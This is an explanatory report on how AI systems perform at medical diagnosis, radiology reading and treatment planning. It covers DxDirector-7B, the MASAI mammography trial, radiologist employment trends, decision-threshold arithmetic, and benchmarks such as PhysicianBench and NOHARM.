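The AI systems in these studies relied on people to examine the patients and describe the findings in words. In the woman's case, somebody had already looked into her throat and recognised the swelling. Xu and colleagues tried to measure how much of this help an AI system needs.

The model DxDirector-7B starts with a patient's vague complaint and generates the next question to settle at each step. If medical knowledge is enough, it also generates the answer. If the answer requires a clinical operation, such as observing a symptom, examining the patient, running a laboratory test or taking a scan, it prompts a doctor to do it and continues once it has the result. In training, strategies that led to correct answers earned the highest rewards, and among those, the ones that required less work from the doctor earned more.

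DxDirector requested about three operations per case. General-purpose models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini requested between four and eight, and older medical models requested nearly ten. Of DxDirector's requests, 97% to 98% also appeared in the specialists' reports on the same cases. The researchers took this overlap as a sign that the requests were useful, but a good request that the specialists hadn't thought of would count as useless.

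The number of operations doesn't measure the doctor's hours, a limitation it shares with the task lists in forecasts of AI and jobs. One operation can be a glance at a rash or a full CT scan, so a low count doesn't mean that the doctor has little to do. The test also used GPT-4o in place of a doctor, so each result came back immediately from a file. Three operations often weren't enough to reach the right diagnosis. DxDirector was more accurate than the models it was compared with, most of which date from 2024 or early 2025, but it got only 63.5% of 1,500 real-world hospital cases and 38.4% of the journal puzzles right.

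DxDirector beat the other models in 14 of 17 departments. It fell short in dermatology, plastic surgery and psychiatry, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the need for contact, observation and conversation with the patient. In a separate test on 160 inpatient cases, an AI judge rated DxDirector's diagnosis as able to replace the specialist's in 75% of heart cases, but in no more than half of dermatology and general surgery cases. Some of this may reflect the limits of text more than those of AI. A model that can read images may be able to diagnose a rash from a photograph alone, but a photograph won't show whether a lump is hard or whether pressing on the abdomen hurts.

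Xu and colleagues count every operation as help from a doctor, but in most hospitals nurses take the blood and radiographers run the scanner. The hand-sanitiser case needed one good question, which an AI system asked, and a laboratory test. A doctor's own hands are needed mainly for the physical examination, and nurses or physician assistants with the right training could do parts of that. The diagnosis would then depend on how well they examine the patient, because an AI system told "abdomen soft" can't feel the abdomen to check.

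## Reading scans: what ten years of AI did to radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images such as X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. AI developers began working on radiology early because the images are digital and the answers can usually be checked. AI software now reads some kinds of scan about as well as radiologists do, and in a Swedish breast screening trial it cut their reading workload by 44%. The United States still has about 10% more radiologists than a decade ago.

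### What Hinton predicted

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, in which a neural network learns patterns from large numbers of examples, would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. A commenter in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* put the longer deadline at November 2026, and took the prediction to mean that deep learning should by then be able to replace radiologists everywhere except where the law requires a trained doctor.

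The economist Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted that AI would do the diagnostic part of a radiologist's work without human help, and he was an expert on that. His advice to stop training radiologists also depended on what else radiologists do, how many scans other doctors would order and what regulators would allow, which were outside his expertise. Two other well-known AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were on stage with Hinton, and neither objected.

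Hinton has since revised the claim. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he told the New York Times in May 2025 he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. According to The Decoder, he now thinks AI is making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient" and more accurate. In a conversation summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he said he was off by about a factor of three, which would turn five years into fifteen and move the predicted date to about 2031.

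Radiology training in the United States often takes five or six years. If the country had taken Hinton's advice, its last new radiologists would have qualified around 2022, in the middle of a shortage, so the advice was bad in 2016. That doesn't settle whether it would be bad today, because a doctor who starts training now will finish around Hinton's revised date and then work for another thirty years.

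The technical prediction has held up better, at least for some images. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a free model from 2017 that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. In breast imaging, *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a system that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists, even though it couldn't see the women's earlier mammograms. It also cites a review of 16 studies in which AI beat radiologists when they read a chosen set of images in an experiment. AI did only about as well as the original readings from real screening programmes, probably because radiologists don't do their best work under test conditions.

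### How hospitals use the software

The system in the Swedish trial is typical. Its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 breast examinations from over ten countries. Given a new mammogram, it calculates a score for the risk of cancer and marks the areas that raised the score. What this does to a radiologist's day depends on how the hospital uses the score:

- In triage, the score decides which scans a radiologist reads first, or how many radiologists read each one.
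- In decision support, a radiologist reads the scan with the marks on the screen, so the software acts as a second pair of eyes.
- Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. AI can take the place of one of them.
- AI can also be an extra, third reader. In a Swedish study that *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes, a high score sent a mammogram to a group discussion even if both radiologists had passed it.

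Only triage and replacement can save much reading. A third reader adds work, since somebody has to discuss the cases it picks out.

Outside screening, much of the software doesn't diagnose anything. GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), a reposted CNN report, mentions software that sharpens images, helps summarise reports and speeds up MRI scans. One company sells a tool that writes the conclusions section of a report, and its co-founder, a former emergency radiologist, says it saves close to an hour per shift.

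### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on AI in screening comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomized trial at four sites in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, one radiologist read each low-risk mammogram and two read each high-risk one, with the suspicious areas marked. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) gives the final results. The counts in the table come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

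| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening catches, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears.

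*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations in the AI group went to a single reader. With the other 10% going to two readers, that averages 1.1 readings per woman (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) instead of two. This is 45% fewer readings, close to the 44% reduction the trial measured.

The evidence that AI reduces interval cancers is weaker than the headlines suggest. ecancer reports a 12% reduction, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse on this measure. They succeeded, but they did not prove that it was better. The AI group also had fewer invasive, large and aggressive interval cancers, but these counts are small and the paper reports them only descriptively.

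The table shows 420 cancers in all in the group screened with AI and 355 in the group screened without it. Women were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups should have started with about the same number. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in their group over the next two years. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been found in that time without AI. Some were presumably dangerous tumours caught early. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* favours the first explanation because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. The next screening rounds should help settle the question, because if the additional cancers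 were caught early, fewer should turn up later in the AI group.

Large programmes elsewhere report similar gains, though they did not assign women at random. In Denmark, radiologists found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, up from 7.0 before it, with fewer false alarms and a third less reading. In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled about the same share of women for more tests.

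MASAI couldn't show whether screening can do without radiologists, because at least one read every mammogram in every group. Jessie Gommers, the first author, gives the same reason for saying that the trial doesn't support replacing them, according to ecancer. The trial also used only one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

Many Swedish regions have already started to use AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Britain is running its own trial first. The trial, EDITH, started in November and will involve nearly 700,000 women, last three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The University of Warwick's *Information for the public* describes three groups: standard double reading, AI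 that looks for missed cancers after a person has read the images, and AI that sorts the images beforehand, as in MASAI.

### Why most alarms are false

False alarms outnumber real cases in breast screening, as they do in a family doctor's practice, because few of the people tested have the disease. At a rate of 0.6%, which is close to the rates in these programmes, 60 out of 10,000 women have breast cancer. An AI system with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% would flag 54 of those cancers and miss six. It would also wrongly flag 5% of the 9,940 women without cancer, or 497.

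share of flagged women who have cancer = 54 / (54 + 497) = 9.8%

Only about one flagged woman in ten has cancer. Catching every cancer would raise that share only to 10.8% (60 out of 557). Raising the specificity to 98.5%, the level in the MASAI trial, reduces the false alarms from 497 to 149 and raises the share to 27%. The share was similar in MASAI's interim analysis, where 28.3% of the women whom radiologists recalled with AI support had cancer.

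False alarms also make work for radiologists. If the first system acted alone, it would recall 5.5% of all women. Radiologists in MASAI recalled 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review. Somebody would have to examine the additional women, scan them again and take tissue samples from some of them. A hospital that bought the system to employ fewer radiologists could need more of them.

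Overall accuracy does not show this. In the example, a program that called every mammogram normal would be right 99.4% of the time but never find a cancer.

### More radiologists, and better paid

The American College of Radiology, the specialty's professional body, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics both expect the number of American radiologists to keep rising. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* cites the College's 2025 forecast, and GRASP Lab gives the Bureau's projection.

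| Measure (United States) | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Active radiologists | About 10% more than ten years earlier | Economist Christoph Herpfer, in Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Average pay | $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year | Medscape, in Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Training places | 1,208 in 2025, a record and 4% more than in 2024 | Mousa, in Gans |
| Employment, 2024 to 2034 | Projected growth of 5%, against 3% for all occupations | Bureau of Labor Statistics, in GRASP Lab |
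| Supply of radiologists over 30 years | Projected growth of 26% | American College of Radiology, in Radiology Business |

This growth is steady but not a boom. The Bureau's 5% would be half the growth of the past decade, and 26% over thirty years is about 8% per decade. The College's figure is a forecast of supply, so it doesn't show how many radiologists hospitals will want. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, but a famous hospital can attract doctors from elsewhere.

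Pay is a better guide to demand than headcount. Training places limit the number of radiologists, so a fall in demand might show up first in what hospitals offer them. There's no sign of that. Mousa gives an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the same period, so the real increase was nearer a tenth. Her figure and Medscape's $571,000 probably describe successive years, since a 9% rise to $571,000 implies an earlier figure of about $524,000, close to hers.

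Vacancies are harder to count. Mousa reports record-high vacancy rates. The recruiting platform RadBoard found 7,469 advertised posts in May 2026, but only 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. As a recruiter, RadBoard also benefits from talk of a shortage. In Britain, the charity Prevent Breast Cancer says almost 12% of posts for breast radiologists and radiographic staff are vacant. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes EDITH but warns that the trial won't remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

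The people who operate the scanners are scarce too. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, estimates that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer radiologic technologists than a labour market of its size should have. Jones also worries that AI is taking over the routine work that beginners used to learn on. If that is happening to radiologists, it hasn't yet reduced the number of training places.

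### Why the jobs survived

Four explanations are common: doctors order more scans, radiologists do much besides reading them, the software is too narrow, and the law requires a physician. All four can be true, but they can't all matter equally, and rough arithmetic helps to estimate how much each one matters.

Caseloads in American radiology rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to a journal of the American College of Radiology that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. Some of this would have happened without AI, because the population is ageing and more Americans have health insurance. The article also credits AI tools that have made imaging cheaper and faster. AI can also create demand more directly. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, whose results came out this month, AI picked out women at high risk of breast cancer despite a clear mammogram. Those who then had an MRI scan had less than a fifth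 of the rate of "early detection failure", according to *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026). A health system that acts on this result will have additional MRI scans to order and read.

Reading scans also takes up only 36% of radiologists' time, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of Mousa's article. They spend the rest supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors, teaching and, for some radiologists, carrying out procedures. Herpfer argues that when AI takes over one or two of doctors' tasks, they spend more time on the others.

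If AI had taken over all the reading, the remaining 64% of the work, multiplied by 1.25 for the larger caseload, would come to 0.80, so hospitals would need 20% fewer radiologists. If AI had instead matched MASAI's 44% saving in reading on every type of scan, it would have freed 16% of a radiologist's time, and hospitals would need 5% more radiologists (0.84 × 1.25 = 1.05). The real increase was about 10%, over a slightly different period. Growing demand and other work could therefore have hidden a saving as large as MASAI's, but not the complete automation that Hinton predicted.

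Accounts from the reading room don't support the idea that radiologists used the hours saved to talk to patients and colleagues. If they had, one could use Herpfer's argument to defend the complete version. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of studies per radiologist keeps rising and that his colleagues are burnt out.

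AI hasn't done most of the reading, partly because the tools are narrow. As Mousa explains, most look for one finding in one type of image, so lung nodules and broken ribs on the same chest CT need separate models. A radiologist would have to run dozens of them to cover a modest part of a day's work, and would get a list of separate answers rather than a description of the patient. Of the 1,357 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, 1,041 are for radiology, which partly reflects how many separate tools it takes. Many models also lose accuracy at a new hospital, where the scanners and patients differ. Mousa reports losses of up to 20 percentage points. Only 48% of radiologists were using AI at all.

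Mammography fits this explanation well. Radiologists read millions of similar images to answer more or less one question, whether there is cancer, and this is also where AI has saved them the most reading. But Mousa's account dates from 2025, and a general model that could report on everything in a scan would remove much of the obstacle it describes.

The last explanation is legal. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance schemes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Liability insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because a faulty model could repeat the same error in thousands of patients. A company that retrains an approved model must get it approved again.

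Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks the law is now the main barrier to replacing many radiologists with AI. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him as saying that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment", but disputes the claim. David Lubarsky, who heads another New York hospital group and sat on a panel with Katz, makes a narrower claim. According to Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, he said that AI correctly reads 99.97% of essentially negative scans in low-risk patients. Even if that is true, the figure doesn't show how many cancers the software would miss, because it covers only scans with little on them. None of the three is neutral, since Katz and Lubarsky run hospitals that would save on salaries and Rad AI sells software to radiologists.

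The payment rule can't be the whole explanation, because it requires a physician to read the scan but doesn't set how long the reading takes. If the software were reliable on every kind of scan, one radiologist could confirm its findings in seconds and do the work of several. Liability is probably the bigger obstacle, because a doctor who can be sued for missing a tumour has good reason to examine the whole image carefully.

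Narrow software and growing demand explain most of what happened to radiologists up to 2025. The law will matter more as the software improves.

### Whether radiology is a guide to other jobs

Gans compares radiologists to the canary that miners took underground to detect gas. A dead canary may have died of something else, but a live one is good evidence that the air is safe. Radiologists were plainly exposed to AI and are thriving, so he is more confident that AI won't displace people in other jobs.

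The main objection to treating radiologists as an early warning for other workers is that the law protects radiologists' jobs. A hospital that dismissed its radiologists would lose its public insurance payments and would have to find somebody else to take legal responsibility for the reports. A company that replaces its translators or illustrators with AI has neither problem, because no law requires a licensed translator to sign the text. On this view, radiologists' pay reflects American health law, so it should not reassure translators.

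The objection is sound for workers without such protection, but much weaker for other doctors, whose work also requires a licence. For a cardiologist or a family doctor, radiology is a reasonable guide to what happens when AI gets good at a central task and the law stays the same, but not to what would happen if legislatures changed the law. They might change it because the software had become good enough, so the legal and technical explanations aren't fully independent.

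A second reason for caution applies to everyone. For most of the decade, radiologists competed with programs that each answered one question about one kind of image. The language models that beat generalist doctors at diagnosis work across the whole of medicine and can explain their answers, so the radiologists' experience can't show much about what ten years with these models would do. The Chinese chain iKang, which ended up needing fewer radiologists, may be a better guide than the American averages.

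The four explanations predict different things, and researchers could check most of them.

| If this is the main reason | Researchers should find that |
|---|---|
| More scans | Hospitals that adopt AI early order more scans per patient than similar hospitals that don't |
| Work beyond reading | Radiologists' reading hours fall after AI arrives, and their other work fills the time |
| Narrow software | Reading time per scan drops once a single model can report on the whole image, with no change in the law |
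| Payment and liability rules | Staffing falls soon after a country lets AI clear scans alone, with no change in the software |

EDITH will help with the second and third rows because it measures workload under fixed rules. It can't help with the last row because at least one person will look at every image. The last row would need a trial in which AI alone clears the lowest-scoring mammograms and researchers count the interval cancers that follow.

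## Choosing a treatment: why the right diagnosis does not settle it

Suppose a hospital patient's chest scan happens to show a 2 cm nodule in the upper part of one lung. The nodule is likely to be cancer, but the next step could reasonably be a biopsy tomorrow, a biopsy next month, a different type of scan or a repeat scan later. The reasoning behind such a choice is called management reasoning. In most tests so far, AI systems have done it at least as well as generalist doctors, but the tests are much better at measuring whether a plan is medically sound than whether it suits the patient.

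### Several acceptable answers

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a nodule. Doctors might consider an immediate biopsy for a patient who is unlikely to come back. If the health system can ensure follow-up, the biopsy can wait until after the patient goes home. A PET scan, which needs no cutting, may suit someone who is reluctant to have an invasive procedure, and repeated scans may be enough for someone with a short life expectancy. Unlike diagnosis, which often has one right answer, management may have none, because every option carries some risk, including "watchful waiting", in which the doctor deliberately holds off and monitors the patient.

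*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a plan has to be acceptable to the patient, fit what the health system can provide and allow for how the disease will develop. Two doctors with the same information about a patient may therefore choose different plans, so researchers usually judge a plan by asking a panel of experts what they consider reasonable.

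### The treatment threshold

The simplest version of the problem has an exact solution. In 1975 the American doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease has to be before treating it is better than leaving it untreated. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the reasoning with four possible outcomes. Each U is a utility, a number for how good the outcome is for the patient.

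| | Patient has the disease | Patient doesn't have it |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | U1 | U2 |
| Don't treat | U3 | U4 |

If the probability of disease is p, the expected utility of each choice is:

treat: p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

don't treat: p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

Let B be the benefit of treating a person who has the disease (U1 − U3), and H the harm of treating a person who doesn't (U4 − U2). Subtracting the second line from the first leaves p × B − (1 − p) × H. Treatment is the better choice when this is above zero, which means when

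p > H / (H + B)

A patient has a 30% chance of having a disease. If H = 1 and B = 4, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, so the doctor should treat. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and the expected harm is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. A second patient also has a 30% chance but is frailer, so H = 4, while B is still 4. Her threshold is 50%, so the doctor should not treat her. The expected benefit is still 1.2, but the expected harm is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. Even if an AI system estimated both probabilities perfectly, the right decision would be to treat the first patient and not the second.

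H also depends on the patient's values, so Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm by a weight for how bad the patient considers it compared with the disease. If the first patient considers the side effects twice as bad as the calculation assumed, H becomes 2, her threshold rises to 33%, and she should decline the treatment.

Doctors often have a third option, ordering a test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease, which depend on the test's reliability and risks as well as on the treatment. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the higher one.

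A doctor can also be certain of the diagnosis and still not know whether to treat. People who have had a clot in a deep vein usually take anticoagulants, which prevent further clots but can cause bleeding, for at least three months. The risk of another clot then falls, and whether to continue depends on how it compares with the risk of a bleed. For such cases, Djulbegovic and colleagues set p to 1 and calculate how high the risk of another clot has to be:

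threshold risk = weight × risk of harm from the drug / share of clots the drug prevents

Suppose the drug prevents 80% of new clots and causes serious bleeding in 4% of patients. A patient who considers a bleed as bad as a clot should continue taking it if her risk of another clot is above 5%. For a patient who considers a bleed three times as bad, the threshold is 15%. If both have a 10% risk, the first should continue and the second should stop, even if their medical records are identical.

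A computer can do this arithmetic instantly, but getting the numbers is harder. Trials give the average benefit and harm for a group, and someone has to ask the patient how much weight she gives each. Doctors rarely use the formula.

### Parsons's case for the doctors

Andrew Parsons, a doctor at the University of Virginia who studies management reasoning, thinks doctors still have the advantage in choosing a treatment. In *Dr. ChatGPT is Getting Remarkably Good at Diagnosing Health Problems* (2026), he accepts that AI is approaching doctors' accuracy at diagnosis and sometimes exceeds it. His explanation, in the version The Conversation published in August as *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026), starts with "illness scripts", a doctor's mental summaries of what a disease looks like, who gets it and how it progresses. Doctors match each patient against these scripts,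 and LLMs do something similar with the patterns in medical texts. Deciding what to do next requires setting priorities, which he thinks works differently. AI can present the options, he argues, but lacks the human touch needed to fit them to the patient.

The explanation is less convincing for treatment than for diagnosis. Medical texts also describe which treatments follow which findings, and doctors have ready-made plans for common situations, which Goh and colleagues (including Parsons) call management scripts. But doctors have to adapt these plans to each patient, so Goh and colleagues were surprised when an LLM helped doctors with management in their trial.

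Some results show AI doing worse at management than at diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes a study in which researchers gave chatbots complete written scenarios. The chatbots diagnosed 95% of the conditions but managed only 56% correctly.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could carry out a plan. It turned 100 real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists into tasks in a working electronic record system. The agent has to find the relevant results, decide what to do, place the orders and write the note, which takes an average of 27 calls to the system. It completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, and each task has 6.7 checkpoints on average.

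Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44% of the diagnosis tasks but only 21% of the treatment planning tasks. The gap was much smaller for the best model, GPT-5.5 (46% and 41%), and two weaker models did slightly better at treatment planning than at diagnosis. There were only 13 diagnosis tasks, so these differences are imprecise.

GPT-5.5 succeeded 46% of the time over all tasks and completed only 28% of them reliably in three separate runs. Because scoring was all-or-nothing, the 46% understates how often it passed individual checkpoints. An agent that passed each checkpoint 89% of the time would complete about 46% of the tasks (0.89 to the power of 6.7), if its errors were independent. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed at clinical reasoning, they had mostly left out a detail, such as a dose or a monitoring plan, and rarely reached a plainly wrong conclusion. When they failed to place an order,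 they had usually written the right one in the note but not entered it.

Neither set of figures includes doctors doing the same tasks. Doctors may also find management harder than diagnosis, so the AI's lower score on management doesn't show that doctors are better at it.

### Doctors and AI with the same patients

Three studies compared the two directly. Goh and colleagues used written cases, and Liévin and colleagues used actors. The third study, from the Cedars-Sinai hospitals in Los Angeles and the company K Health, used real online visits. The figures given here for that study come from a critical appraisal by Shahriar in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*.

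| Study | Patients | Measure | Doctors | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 5 written cases | Share of available marks | 35.7% | 43.7% |
| Liévin and colleagues | 100 cases played by actors | First-visit plans rated appropriate | 72% | 95% |
| Cedars-Sinai and K Health | 461 urgent care visits | Recommendations rated optimal or reasonable | 79% | 86% |

In the first study, 92 doctors had an hour for up to five cases. They received the facts in stages and couldn't go back to change an answer. The half who could use GPT-4 scored 43.0%. The scores are low because of the marking. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the trial, explains that five experts drew up a list for each case and gave points for everything they considered reasonable. A more complete answer scores higher, but a score of 40% doesn't mean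 that a doctor passed or failed.

GPT-4's lead over the doctors who worked without it narrowly missed statistical significance. Doctors who had GPT-4 scored significantly higher than those who didn't, by 6.5 points, but the difference shrank to 3.7 points when the researchers adjusted for the length of the answers. The graders did not deduct marks for wrong answers. They separately rated the potential for severe harm, and found it in 7.7% of the answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it. Brodeur and colleagues later reported a score of 89% for o1-preview, apparently on the same five cases, since their scores for the doctors match the medians here. GPT-4's result is therefore a poor guide to how newer models perform.

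The trial gives Parsons only weak support. GPT-4 raised the doctors' scores by 12 points on diagnostic questions and by six on management questions, but the margins of error overlap. Comparisons with the group's earlier trial on diagnosis are mixed. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92% in that trial and doctors 74%, a wider gap than in management. Yet access to GPT-4 raised the doctors' diagnostic scores by only two points. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, warns that the difference between the two trials may come from the tasks, the available information or the scoring.

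Liévin and colleagues tested a new version of AMIE, the Google system that had already outperformed doctors at diagnosis by text chat. One part talks to the patient. Another searches clinical guidelines, drafts four plans and merges them into one with references within about a minute. Actors playing patients had three visits with AMIE and three with one of 21 primary care doctors from Canada and India, and reported new symptoms and test results each time. The doctors had the same guidelines. Three specialists then rated each plan without knowing who had written it.

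| AMIE against doctors | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan appropriate | 95% v 72% | 96% v 80% | 98% v 81% |
| Treatment appropriate | 87% v 66% | 90% v 62% | 94% v 71% |
| Treatment precise enough | 96% v 62% | 95% v 65% | 95% v 67% |

A precise plan names the drug, the dose and how long to take it. Doctors normally enter these in an ordering system that suggests standard doses, but here they had to type them as free text. So their prescriptions would probably have included some of the details missing from their plans.

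The choice of cases also favoured AMIE. The researchers based them on British guidelines, so each had a definite answer, and AMIE could read hundreds of pages of guidelines during the visit. The doctors picked suitable guidelines about as often as AMIE did, but at the second visit their treatments followed the guidelines in 75% of cases, compared with 93% for AMIE. Some of those departures may have been mistakes, but experienced doctors depart from guidelines more often than novices do, so a departure isn't always an error.

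AMIE and the doctors were both weak on drug knowledge. Even with reference material, AMIE got 58% of the harder questions right in a separate test about medicines, and the doctors got 48%.

Specialists and actors rated the conversations on features of good management, including how well AMIE and the doctor built a relationship and adjusted the plan. In a typical comparison, the two tied in 49% of cases, AMIE did better in 47% and the doctor did better in 7% (these are medians, so they don't add up to 100%). The ratings don't support the idea that doctors have a better human touch, but the doctors had to work by text chat, as in the earlier AMIE study, and patients might rate them higher in person. Liévin and colleagues say that AMIE isn't ready for clinical care.

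The Cedars-Sinai and K Health study used real patients rather than invented ones. Before an online visit, each patient answered about 25 questions in a chat, and the AI recommended a diagnosis and a treatment if it was confident enough. The doctor's decision completely matched the recommendation in 57% of the visits, although the AI made its suggestions before the visit and may have influenced some doctors. Among the inferior recommendations in the other 199 visits, reviewers considered 71 from doctors and 40 from the AI to be inadequate or potentially harmful.

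Shahriar, a doctor training in internal medicine in Chicago, points out that the AI's confidence was too low to make a recommendation in 21% of otherwise suitable visits. The researchers excluded these visits, but doctors have to treat hard cases too. The reviewers also knew which recommendations came from the AI, and eight of the study's authors worked for K Health. Such bias could explain a lead of only seven points.

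Most of these patients had simple complaints such as coughs and urinary symptoms. Even so, in 114 of the 199 visits where the doctor and the AI differed, the first two reviewers were more than one grade apart on a four-grade scale. If experts disagree this much about simple complaints, small differences between doctors and AI don't mean much.

### Harmful advice and missing advice

A plan can be good on the whole and still include one instruction that injures the patient, or leave out the one test that matters. Wu, Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark to count such errors. It uses 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor at Stanford had asked a specialist for written advice. The researchers compiled 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to an emergency department. Three doctors, at least two of them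 specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9:

- A score of 7 to 9 means that the action is appropriate, so a model that leaves it out makes an error of omission.
- A score of 1 to 3 means that it is inappropriate, so a model that recommends it makes an error of commission.
- Actions from 4 to 6 are uncertain and don't count as harmful either way.

The closer a score is to 1 or 9, the more serious the error. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe.

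Wu and colleagues revised the study in July 2026, using newer models and ten variants of each case. The lowest figure in the first column comes from the paper's "number needed to harm", the number of cases for every one with a severe error.

| | First version, December 2025 | Revised version, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with potential for severe harm, best to worst model | 8.7% to 22.2% | 2.9% to 24.6% |
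| Omissions as a share of severe errors | 76.6% | Over 80% |
| Potential for severe harm if the advice is to do nothing | 29% | 37% |

The best models have improved a lot, but poor ones are still in use. Models make severe errors much more often by leaving out a vital test than by recommending a dangerous drug.

These percentages describe what could happen if somebody followed the advice and did nothing else. They don't count injured patients. The automatic grader also often scored an action as missing when it was only implied. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the advice might add routinely. The errors matter more when patients read the advice by themselves, or when an AI system acts on its own plan.

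Every model did better than doing nothing, which is the relevant comparison for a patient who can't get a specialist's opinion. But in all 100 cases a doctor had already felt the need for help, so doing nothing would probably cause less harm among ordinary patients. In the first version, safety was highest among moderately restrained models and lower among those that kept most strictly to clearly appropriate actions.

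Ten internal medicine doctors also worked through 30 of the cases for the first version, using their normal reference works but no AI. The best model beat the doctors by 9.7 points on a safety score that weights errors by severity, but the doctors beat the weakest models by 19 points. For the revised version, 101 generalists wrote plans with and without AI. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their scores, although they left out many of its good suggestions. Adding all its recommendations to the doctors' own plans would have produced higher scores than either achieved alone, so doctors and AI apparently overlook different things.

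### Changing the plan when the facts change

Script concordance tests check whether a doctor or an AI model revises its view by the right amount. Each question describes a case and a possible diagnosis or action, adds a new finding, and asks how much more or less likely the diagnosis becomes, or how much more or less suitable the action becomes. Experts often disagree, so the usual scoring gives partial credit for less popular answers. For example, if six out of ten experts think a new kidney result makes a drug somewhat less suitable, three think it makes no difference and one thinks it makes the drug much less suitable, then "somewhat less suitable" earns a full point, "no difference" earns 3/6 of a point and "much less suitable" earns 1/6.

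SCT-Bench contains 750 of these questions from ten international collections. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* warns that a system can score nearly perfectly on multiple-choice tests of medical knowledge and still do poorly on SCT-Bench, where new information may conflict with the old.

In one of the PhysicianBench failures, a 69-year-old woman had secondary adrenal insufficiency, in which the adrenal glands make too little cortisol because the signal from the brain is weak. Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosed the primary form, in which the glands themselves are damaged, based on a high level of another hormone, renin. It then recommended an unnecessary drug that can raise blood pressure. AMIE's plans remained appropriate as new results came in, which is encouraging, but the updates in that study stayed close to the patient's main complaint, so AMIE had less opportunity to make mistakes.

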